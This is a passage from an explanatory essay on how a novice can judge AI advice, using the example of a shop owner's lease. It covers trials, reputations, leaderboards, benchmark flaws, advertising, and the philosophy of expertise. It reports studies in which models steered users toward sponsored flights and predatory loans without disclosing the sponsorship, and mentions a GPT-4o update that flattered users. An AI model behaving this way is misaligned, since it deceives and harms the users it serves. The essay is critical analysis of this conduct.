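In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues at first suggested that this difference arose because weaker businesses had asked about harder problems, such as how to avoid bankruptcy. Their later analysis found that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but had acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions. Weaker businesses with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than similar businesses without it. Cutting prices loses money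 if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. Some of the stronger businesses made changes that suited them better, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

This explanation fits the medical trial, where people also struggled to choose among suggestions, but it is less certain than the main result because the researchers inferred it afterwards from messages and survey answers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access", and said there is some evidence that human coaches could help make up for a lack of it.

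Human advice may have uneven effects too. Otis and colleagues cite a review in which in-person training raised small businesses' profits by 10 per cent on average. But most of those studies did not report separate results for weaker and stronger businesses, so it is unclear whether the training also harmed some businesses.

### How an average can hide harm

AI advice can produce a real average benefit in a trial while harming many of its users. Suppose researchers test an AI adviser on shops, 70 per cent of which have experienced owners.

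| Owners | Share of the trial | Effect on yearly profit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 70% | +£2,000 | +£1,400 |
| New | 30% | −£1,500 | −£450 |
| All | 100% | | +£950 |

The researchers could correctly report that the adviser raised profits by £950 on average. A new owner who relied on this figure would expect to gain £950 but would probably lose money. The average also depends on who took part. If only 43 per cent of the owners had been experienced, the gains and losses would have cancelled out, and the same adviser would have seemed to have no effect.

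Separate results for new owners would be more useful to a new owner, but the −£1,500 is also an average. Some new owners may have gained from the adviser, but the trial can't show which ones, because no owner was observed both with and without it.

Dividing people into groups can also produce false alarms. If researchers compare results across 20 unrelated traits that make no real difference, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter by the usual 5 per cent standard. The Kenyan finding is less vulnerable to this problem because Otis and colleagues named only three traits in advance: earlier business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a detectable difference. If it did not matter, a difference as large as the one in the working paper would arise by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. Multiplying by three to allow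 for the three traits gives about 4 per cent, slightly below the 5 per cent standard.

### Favourable results and weaker evidence

Otis and colleagues cite several trials in which AI helped people write business documents or answer customers' questions, with average gains of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. The weaker workers usually gained the most, the opposite of what happened in Kenya. They think the results differ because the experimenters in those trials set narrow tasks on which the AI's help was mostly good or mostly bad, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which suggestions to use. If they are right, the shop owner could expect more from AI help with a letter to her landlord than from its advice about whether to sign.

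A favourable result may also concern something other than advice. According to the news site gentic.news, a trial with 515 start-ups found that revenue was 1.9 times as high in companies whose founders had been randomly assigned to see examples of other firms using AI. This suggests that learning how to use AI can increase revenue, but it does not show that AI's advice is good.

Other studies compare answers without measuring what happened to people who followed them. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice on well-being above the most popular advice on Reddit. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a business-school article by Vereckey, reports that AI systems encourage people to save more and spread their investments, but often fail to adjust their advice properly when someone loses their job. Such studies can reveal bad advice quickly, but they can't show whether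 readers will understand good advice and act on it.

People who use AI for legal help seem to judge it much more favourably than lawyers do. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI systems for legal help. Among those who described a definite result, favourable accounts outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1. Nobody verified these accounts, and people who won may have been more eager to post. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers who specialised in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury judged chatbots' advice to be incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. Both findings could be accurate, because someone who settles a claim for £2,000 may be delighted and never learn that a lawyer would have asked for £10,000. A trial could compare the settlements of chatbot users with those of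 people who had a lawyer.

### Applying a trial to one's own question

The shop owner may not get the 15 per cent rise in profits that AI advice brought to the stronger Kenyan businesses, even though she has traded successfully for years. The typical owner in the trial was 26 and had been in business for a year, and even the most profitable businesses mostly made only a few hundred dollars a month. Her success may also come from knowing about shoes. If the stronger owners benefited because they could recognise good suggestions, she may be more like the weaker ones when the advice is about leases.

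She also has a newer model, which may well know more about leases than GPT-4 did in 2023, but not every change since then has necessarily been an improvement. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred GPT-4o to the later GPT-5 on nearly every measure. Even with a better model, the result would still depend on what she told it and which of its suggestions she followed.

The trial measured revenue and profits, which matter to her, but only for two months. A bad lease might not cost her anything until the fourth year. The comparison group had a guide that they hardly used, whereas she could pay a solicitor. Even if the trial had found large benefits for every kind of business, it would not have shown that she could safely do without a solicitor.

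## Reputation, ratings and the adviser's interests

The shop owner has scored only two answers about commercial leases, and no trial has tested her AI system on that subject. Many small businesses have probably asked the same system about their rent, and if someone collected what happened to them, she could learn more from that than from all the leases she will ever sign. She might learn of such experience through the system's reputation, but a reputation can also consist of praise from people who never found out whether the advice was good.

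### When a reputation is evidence

Suppose three friends tell the shop owner that the system is excellent on leases. The first signed a lease on its advice last month and is delighted. The second had a solicitor review the system's advice afterwards, and the solicitor found nothing wrong. The third heard about it from the first. Only the second friend has any real evidence that the advice was sound, so the shop owner should count the three recommendations as one. She can find this out by asking each friend what happened and how they know.

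Goldman gives the example of a rumour, which is no better supported when a second, third and fourth person pass on the same story. The agreement of a guru's followers also adds no support to the guru's opinion, even if the guru is usually right. Similarly, twenty articles that recommend an AI system may all depend on one press release.

People also have to report failures as readily as successes. Suppose two systems each give lease advice to 1,000 shop owners, and A advises 700 well while B advises 500 well. If half of the satisfied customers post a review but only one in ten of the unhappy ones does, A gets 350 good reviews and 30 bad ones, or 92 per cent good. B gets 250 good and 50 bad, or 83 per cent. The reviews rank the systems correctly but make both look much better than they are. If B's maker then directs unhappy customers to a complaints form, so that only one in 50 posts a review,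 B's score rises to 96 per cent and overtakes A's.

This example generously assumes that customers know whether they got good advice. When the advice is about a lease, many of the 500 people B advised badly would still be satisfied.

### Learning alone and learning together

Douven and Kriegeskorte ran two versions of their simulation of 376 agents to test how much sharing helps. In one, each agent learned whom to trust only from its own experience. In the other, the agents shared what they had learned.

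Each agent starts with an urn that contains one ball for every agent, including itself. In each round, it picks a claim at random, draws a ball and looks up the probability that the named agent gave to the claim. The program then reveals whether the claim is true and scores both agents:

Brier score = (stated probability − truth)²

Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and a lower score is better. An agent that gave a true claim a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.04, while one that gave it 60 per cent scores 0.16. The first agent then adds a ball to its urn with the name of whichever agent scored better, or its own name if they tied. In the sharing version, the program pools all the urns before each round, and every agent draws from the pool.

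Agents learned a good deal even on their own. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and how often that agent was right reached about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. When agents shared their results, the community found its most accurate members sooner. The gap was not very large, but it appeared consistently across 1,000 simulations of each version. Sharing helps because it supplies more results: after ten rounds, a lone agent has only ten to cover 376 possible advisers, while the pool has 3,760, about ten for each adviser.

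Douven and Kriegeskorte built most of the conditions for an informative reputation into their simulation. Each new ball records a comparison with the true answer, so agents cannot spread hearsay or reward charm. Agents also add balls for themselves, but only when the revealed answer justifies it. If the program never revealed the answers, the agents would have no results to share.

The model gives too little weight to failures. An adviser that does worse gets no new ball but keeps the ones it has, including any it won by luck. Douven and Kriegeskorte call such advisers "dead wood" and suggest adding a second urn to record failures, so that an agent could discard an adviser after, say, three. Similarly, old praise for an AI system can stay online after the system has got worse.

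### What an AI system's reputation is made of

Douven and Kriegeskorte use the shared urn as a simple model of leaderboards, citation indexes and other public signs of quality. Public signs of an AI system's quality rarely record a comparison with the truth as directly as the balls in the urn do.

| Source of reputation | What it measures | Who measures it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
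| Brand and popularity | How many people know or use the system | Developers and market researchers | Marketing raises it, and it may outlast the model that earned it |
| User ratings | How pleased people were | Users who choose to respond | Flattery and selective requests for reviews raise them |
| Benchmark scores | Share of a fixed set of problems solved | Developers and research groups | Models may have seen the problems, or the marking may be faulty |
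| Preference leaderboards | Which of two answers people prefer | Volunteers who vote | Developers can tune models to voters' tastes |
| Outside audits | Whatever the auditors test | Researchers, regulators or hired firms | The model may change, or the developer may choose a lenient auditor |
| Developer's own reports | What the developer decides to test and publish | The developer | The developer can leave out bad results |

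Popularity is some evidence of quality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October 2026, reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. So many people would be unlikely to keep using a system that was bad at everything. But they mostly stay because of things they can judge, such as whether an email reads well, so the system could give poor advice on leases and still keep nearly all of them. People also rate an AI system as more competent when it takes their side, which makes user ratings even less reliable.

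### A benchmark that stopped measuring skill

Benchmarks can mislead, although they seem more objective because a program can mark the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to show how well their models wrote software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent of those examined, and about 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

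The two faults raise the score of a model that remembers a solution from training and lower the score of one that finds a correct but unexpected solution. When most models were failing most of the problems, a large improvement probably still reflected some gain in skill. Near the top of the scale, a model could gain the last few points by remembering the solutions that faulty tests accept, so a buyer comparing two high scores could not tell whether the better one reflected skill or memory.

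Even a perfect coding benchmark would barely help the shop owner judge advice about leases. A set of recent, unpublished lease questions from her own country, with answers marked by property lawyers, would be much more useful.

### Voting for the better answer

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, ask whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers cannot memorise the answers in advance, because visitors ask new questions every day.

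Developers can still improve their ratings in other ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests between 243 models and found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions can raise the rating through luck alone. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each measured rating by 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high. The chosen version may also really please voters more, perhaps because it is chattier, without being more accurate.

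The site's operators disputed the criticism, saying they published a rating only for the version a developer released. According to The Decoder, they also denied that testing many versions automatically gave a developer an advantage. In a longer reply, Arena argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It also promised to state that every developer could test several versions, and to mark some ratings as provisional until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The programmer Simon Willison found the first response disappointing because developers could still submit dozens of versions and hide all but one score.

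Arena's argument holds for luck, because new votes will lower a rating that was high by chance, but they won't lower the rating of a version that voters like for its style.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had very unequal access to data from the site. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

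Surge AI, which has an interest because it sells data for training AI systems, checked 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long tasks with serious consequences. That is probably too sweeping, because voters often know the answer to what they ask or can see that code doesn't run. It fits the lease question better, because if most voters cannot tell whether a repairs clause is normal, collecting more of their votes won't help.

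The ratings can also go out of date. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. They also note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

### Audits and developers' own reports

An outside audit can avoid many of these problems if the auditors choose the questions and publish whatever they find. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a first-person preference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for AI Overviews. Yet the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, which someone who asked only once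 would not have seen.

This finding would be hard to get from a leaderboard, where each voter sees an answer once. But an audit's results apply only to the versions the auditors tested, and perhaps only to the channel they used to access them. Developers also offer their models to programmers through a separate channel, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend testing systems under the conditions consumers face.

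Developers know the most about their own systems and have the most reason to be selective about what they report. Their reports deserve more weight when they embarrass the developer, as OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did. A developer that reports one failure may still keep quiet about others, so a frank report is better evidence about that failure than about the system as a whole.

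### Borrowed reputations

Some AI advisers come with a reputation that a person earned. Zhang Xuefeng was a well-known adviser who helped Chinese families choose universities and degree subjects. After he died on 24 March 2026, independent developers used his books, interviews and speeches to build AI versions of him. Many were "skills", packages of instructions that make a general AI system answer in his manner. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analyses 115 posts about these AI versions on the social network Xiaohongshu, and some of the comments.

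Zhang's name suggests that the advice reflects his judgment, but the answers depend on the underlying model and on the instructions and sources other people chose. One user got different results from those in the published demonstrations and partly blamed the model. Commenters also doubted that his knowledge would last, because admissions rules and job prospects change, and one expected it to be obsolete in a year or two. A developer proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. That might keep the advice current, but the system would then be giving other people's advice under his name. Another user complained that the system only repeated the user's own inclinations in Zhang's style.

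Nobody clearly took responsibility for the advice. One advertisement offered parents a personal consultation with Zhang at home, but ended by saying that the seller provided only installation. The developer who had proposed the new training called the system "a toy" when a critic attacked it.

One family did report getting useful advice. A student's older sibling bought nearly 600 pages of admissions records, used an AI system to extract the data and found courses the family had not considered. The sibling also found errors in the data and urged readers to check the details. The advice was usable mostly because of the records and the family's own work. Shi and DiFranzo studied what people posted, not how students fared, so the advice may have been better or worse than the posts suggest.

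While Zhang was alive, he could have lost clients by giving bad advice, and some of them paid 11,999 or 17,999 yuan for a package. Now the people who control the advice risk his reputation more than their own. The shop owner could face a milder form of this problem if she found an AI lease adviser that carried a law firm's name. She should ask whether the firm's solicitors check its answers and whether the firm accepts responsibility for them.

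### Interests as evidence

If two experts disagree and only one has a reason to mislead, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. They can also distort an honest expert's judgment, so a novice can take them into account without suspecting anyone of lying.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, while studies funded by drug companies did so 5 per cent of the time. The gap doesn't show how much bias there was, because companies may have funded studies of the more promising drugs, in which case many of their favourable conclusions could have been correct. But a reader who doesn't know the reason for the gap should be more cautious about a favourable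 conclusion from a company-funded study.

An adviser's interest weakens some of its answers more than others. The adviser in the earlier example recommends signing 80 per cent of good leases and 20 per cent of bad ones. Suppose letting agents start paying the company behind it, and it now recommends half of the leases it would have rejected before.

| Adviser | Recommends signing a good lease | Recommends signing a bad lease | Chance that signing is right after "sign" | Chance that signing is right after "don't sign" |
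|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payments | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| After the payments | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The last two columns assume that, before she asked, signing was as likely to be right as wrong. The payments make "sign" much weaker evidence, but "don't sign" remains just as informative because it goes against the adviser's interest.

This reasoning requires knowing which way the adviser's interest biases the advice. It also helps little when every adviser has the same interest. Goldman warns that a bias across a whole field makes agreement among its experts harder to interpret, and the same would be true of AI systems if letting agents paid all their developers.

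### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertising became a substantial business for AI assistants in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By late October, OpenAI was extending the adverts to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) notes that the adverts appear only on the Free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. OpenAI had also begun testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. Google has shown adverts in AI Overviews on desktop computers since May 2025.

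An advert can appear beside an answer without affecting it, and none of these facts shows that adverts affect ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have instead tested what models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to recommend flights, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poorer.

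In related tests, models rarely lied about the facts but often left out something the user would want to know. GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship 89 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that such omissions could break American rules on deceptive advertising if a company did this with real customers. When the sponsor offered something likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71 per cent of the time.

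Whether the fault lies with the models or the company makes little difference to the user, who cannot see the instructions and gets the expensive flight either way. One could argue that the experiment shows how companies could misuse the models rather than a fault in the models, because they were only doing what the company had asked. Wu and colleagues reply that the instruction left the models free to put the user first, and that some often did.

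Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of the experiment with 12 models and came close to one of the original study's main results, reports that a short request was enough. This works well for flights, where anyone can compare prices. The shop owner could ask for a table of lease terms, but she wouldn't know which terms had been left out.

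A company could also influence a choice without changing how the system ranks the options. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks users mainly about features on which the sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best matches those answers. The researchers demonstrated this with simulated shoppers and did not show that any company does it. An assistant advising the shop owner on a lease might ask how much she values a fixed rent but never whether she plans to sell the business.

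Ordinary accuracy tests could easily fail to detect that a system steers its users towards sponsors. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling models to work adverts into their answers lowered their scores by only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks.

Paying for a plan without adverts removes one conflict of interest. But a company funded by subscriptions still gains by keeping users happy, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

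### What each adviser stands to lose

The shop owner may also want to know what happens to the adviser if the advice is bad. Suppose she compares a solicitor who charges £1,500 to review the lease with an AI system that costs £20 a month.

| What bad advice can cost | Solicitor | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator can end the solicitor's career | Usually has no professional licence to lose |
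| Liability | She can sue for negligence, and the solicitor carries insurance | Depends on the terms of use and on law that is still developing |
| Customers | One client matters, and local businesses talk | One user hardly matters, but a scandal could drive away millions |

Companies are sometimes held to what their chatbots say. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada eventually had to honour a refund its chatbot had promised under a policy that did not exist. But that case concerned an airline's promise to its own customer, so it doesn't show that an AI provider would have to pay for a bad lease.

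*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), by six researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, distinguishes trust from confidence. Trusting someone involves a belief about their motives or values. Confidence can rest on outside rules, such as professional standards and laws, so a patient can have it in a doctor they have never met. The shop owner can have confidence in a solicitor in the same way, without knowing the solicitor's character. She has fewer outside rules to rely on with an AI provider, so the provider's own incentives matter more.

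AI providers can have strong incentives to avoid giving bad advice. A solicitor who misreads a break clause harms one client and may settle the claim privately. If a popular AI system misreads the same clause for thousands of people, journalists and researchers can reproduce the error and publish it, and the provider could lose large business customers as well as individual users. The provider can also correct the error for everyone at once. Manzini and colleagues note that developers have reason to serve users' interests because they want people to adopt their products and stay loyal, but that serving users can conflict with other goals, such as profit. Their example is an assistant that seems like a trusted friend but favours hotels and airlines that have paid for access to the user.

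A maker's reputation also suffers only from the mistakes that people notice. Suppose one AI system gives bad advice to one user in five, and a better one gives it to one in ten. If the advice is about card terminals, users notice every failure, and the complaint rates are 20 and 10 per cent. If it is about leases and only one victim in 50 discovers the mistake, the rates are 0.4 and 0.2 per cent. The second system still gives bad advice half as often, but hardly any customer would notice the difference, so its maker gains little from paying for the improvement. The maker would gain much more if an auditor regularly had property lawyers mark each system's lease advice and published the scores.

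## Signs of expertise in the answer and its source

Until an auditor publishes such scores, the shop owner can look for signs of competence in the answer and in what she knows about the system behind it. People often judge strangers this way. Goldman imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which is far easier to believe if the speaker is a mathematics professor than if the speaker is nine years old. An AI system gives the shop owner fewer of these signs, because it answers questions about leases, soup and calculus in much the same manner.

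### What makes someone an expert

According to Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than other people isn't enough. If most people had many false beliefs about leases, someone who avoided a few of them still wouldn't be an expert. The skill can include knowing where to look things up, so a system that has to search case law before answering could still be an expert.

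Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. A person could know all the evidence and opinions and still be largely wrong about the primary questions. Goldman would call that person an expert only in a weak sense. An AI system could give an excellent summary of what lawyers have written about long leases and still be wrong about whether this shop owner should sign this one.

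### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Goldman's definition requires beliefs, and many philosophers doubt that AI systems have any. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, avoids the problem by asking what a system does. He discusses epistemic authorities, which are roughly sources that are much better placed than a particular person to find the truth in some field and can help that person find it. Unlike an expert, an authority doesn't have to know more than most of the community, so an AI system could be an authority for the shop owner without being an expert on leases.

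Lange thinks some systems already qualify, and he cites ones that read certain medical scans more accurately than doctors. He adds that laypeople often can't follow an AI system's reasoning, just as they can't follow an expert's. This similarity is not evidence of competence, because a poor system can be equally hard to follow.

According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), the philosopher Rico Hauswald defines an epistemic authority more broadly, as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. This is an awkward result for a definition of authority, but someone who only wants to know the tree's age can still rely on the rings.

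Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a bioethics institute in Zurich, adds that Ferrario and colleagues allow AI a weak kind of authority in some contexts. They also think that a person who successfully uses an AI system can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that access to a good system is not enough to create such an expert hybrid.

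Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison of AI with human experts against a recent critic. They say the comparison was meant to prove only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case, which could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

This dispute suggests what the shop owner should ask, but settling it would not tell her whether to sign. Bell points out that a new definition of authority doesn't help anyone choose between two AI systems, since both might satisfy it, or neither. With a thermometer, people want to know whether someone has tested it, and over what range of temperatures. With a solicitor, they can also ask for reasons and raise objections. If AI systems are partly like both, she can use both approaches, as long as she remembers that a system's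 explanation may not work like a solicitor's.

Whether AI systems understand their subject also matters for unusual cases. Someone who has memorised the answers to a thousand common questions about leases may do very well until a lease combines clauses in an odd way. If AI systems lack understanding in a way that makes them fail on such cases, their success with ordinary leases is weaker evidence that they will be right about an unusual one. But the failures would be the reason for caution, and researchers can look for them without first agreeing on what understanding is.

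Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human adviser, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. He borrows a test for analogies from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The two things must share observable features, those features must help produce the property of interest in the familiar case, and no known difference may break that connection in the new case. A record of right answers passes this test fairly easily. Other signs of human expertise do less well because an AI system may show them for different reasons.

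### Two ways to learn from an argument

When an adviser gives reasons, a novice can use them in two ways. Goldman calls the first direct argumentative justification. The novice is justified in believing the conclusion because she has become justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support it. The shop owner can do this with the comparison of her rent and sales, but not with the full recommendation, because even if all four reasons were true, she couldn't tell whether they were enough to justify signing.

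With indirect argumentative justification, the listener draws a conclusion about the speaker. Suppose a solicitor and a letting agent argue in front of a tenant about whether she should sign a lease. The solicitor answers every reason the agent gives for signing, but the agent can't answer the solicitor's points. The tenant can't tell whether the solicitor's answers are correct, but a good explanation for what she heard is that the solicitor knows more about leases, and people who know more are more likely to be right.

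This inference has two steps, and either can fail. Suppose the person who does better in such arguments is the better expert 75 per cent of the time, and the better expert is right in 80 per cent of their disagreements about whether to sign. If doing better in the argument has no other connection with the truth, the chance that the winner is right is

(0.75 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.65

or 65 per cent. That is worth having for a listener who started with no idea, but it is lower than either of the figures it came from.

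The shop owner usually has no solicitor to argue with her AI system, so she has to raise objections herself, and as a novice she may miss the important ones. Whether the system's reply depends on the objection matters more than whether it can reply at all. A competent adviser should reconsider a five-year lease if she mentions that she hopes to sell the business in two years, but not if she mentions that she has just painted the stockroom. If the system gives way to both objections, or smoothly dismisses both, she has learned very little about its knowledge of leases.

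An experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how strongly being persuaded by an answer indicates that it is true. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' students were about 1.7 times as likely to give way to the AI adviser when it argued for the truth as when it argued for a falsehood. If the adviser was equally likely to argue for either, being persuaded would raise the probability that it was right from 50 to 63 per cent. This may overstate the value of the arguments, because some students who resisted a false one may already have known the answer.

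### When polish can be bought

Goldman allows that a quick, smooth reply may show that a speaker has met an objection before and thought about it. But he considers this a much weaker sign than having an answer at all, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is good money to be made from a convincing one. The sophists of ancient Greece sold lessons in speaking well, and in adversarial legal systems each side has reason to pay for a persuasive expert witness.

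Polish is still some evidence of expertise in a human adviser, because it usually takes effort. Someone who has never studied property law will find it hard to talk about break clauses for half an hour without hesitating or muddling the terms. A person could learn to sound like a property lawyer without learning the law, but learning some law as well would often be easier.

An AI system doesn't have to know much about leases to write well about them. Training on enormous amounts of text lets it produce correct grammar, technical terms and neat headings on nearly any subject. In Hesse's terms, this is a known difference that breaks the connection between fluency and knowledge. A good answer and a bad one may both be fluent because the same system wrote them. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the ways people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind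 of challenge.

The table uses invented figures to show how much difference this could make. The last column assumes that the listener thought good and bad advice equally likely before hearing the adviser.

| Adviser | Good advice that sounds fluent | Bad advice that sounds fluent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that fluent advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without coaching | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
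| People with professional coaching | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| An AI system | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 51% |

An AI system can make an answer sound better without making it more likely to be right. If the shop owner asks for the same advice "in the style of a senior property solicitor", she will probably get longer sentences and more references to clauses. She might find that version more convincing, even though her request added no information about the lease.

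In the trial by Maier and colleagues, people found ChatGPT-5.5 much more convincing than human advisers, even though both suggested almost the same donation on average. Style may partly explain the difference, but ChatGPT-5.5 may also have given better reasons.

### What the adviser was in a position to know

Some signs depend less on style. Goldman describes resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You can then reject his descriptions without knowing anything about cars.

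The shop owner can also check whether the AI system had the information it needed. It could forecast rents on her street better than a general guess only if it had recent rents from her area, and she can see whether the answer links to any. If it had only her draft lease and her accounts, the forecast came from general knowledge about towns and shops, however precise it sounds. A statement about what is "normal" also comes from general knowledge if the system had no information about which country she is in.

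Checking whether an AI system has the information it needs works better for rejecting advice than for accepting it, because a system with a list of local rents may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Whether people read the explanations

Developers and regulators often hope that explanations will help users notice when an AI system is wrong, but this can only happen if users read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that participants in their online study would read the explanations, and were surprised by the results.

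Each participant looked at the records of 15 students at a Portuguese university, including grades, family background and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI suggestion and made a final choice. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases (73 per cent). Some people saw no explanation, while others saw which facts counted for or against the suggestion, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covered 283 people, none of whom learned during the task whether their answers were right.

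In the later part of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent did not follow it. Across the whole study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 per cent of cases.

The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how careless people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to study its explanation. A few may also have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. But the result shows that most people can miss a sentence that makes no sense in an explanation they are given.

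Their accuracy suggests that skimming did participants little harm. They were right 65.5 per cent of the time before the advice and 72.3 per cent after it, about the same as the 73 per cent they would have scored by copying every suggestion without reading anything. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people took longer over harder cases. These figures combine people with and without explanations, so they can't be used to measure what the explanations added.

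People spent longer on the advice when it came with an explanation than when it didn't, roughly four times as long if the explanation was text. They spent a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. That is a sensible way to save time for someone whose first choice is usually right. The shop owner doesn't trust her own first choice about the lease. If she was hoping to sign, she may skim the four reasons because they agree with what she wants, and miss the one that doesn't make sense.

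### Reasoning shown with the answer

Many AI systems can display several paragraphs of reasoning before an answer. The shop owner could treat this text as an argument or as data about how the system reached its answer. As an argument, it is only as good as the premises and steps she can assess, wherever it came from. If it relies on a break clause in year three that would let her leave early, she can look for the clause in the draft.

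The text is useful as data only if it reflects what led to the answer. In the first round of the study by Spillner and colleagues, the researchers needed an AI that was wrong fairly often, so they decided in advance what it would suggest for each student. They then calculated which facts fitted each suggestion and highlighted those. The highlights looked like the reasons for the suggestions, but they had played no part in producing them.

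A system may well be using the reasoning it displays when, for example, it writes out a calculation before giving the total. But a novice can't tell from the text whether it is. A long, careful-looking display could also persuade her that the system had considered everything important, even if the text never mentions that she might sell the business.

### Stated confidence

Lange worries that AI systems lack the signs that reveal a failing human authority, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is too strong for chatbots, which often hedge and will state their confidence as a percentage when asked, but the worry is reasonable. A solicitor who pauses before answering may reveal a doubt he would rather hide. An AI system's hedges are part of the text it generates, and training can make them more or less common without changing the accuracy of its answers.

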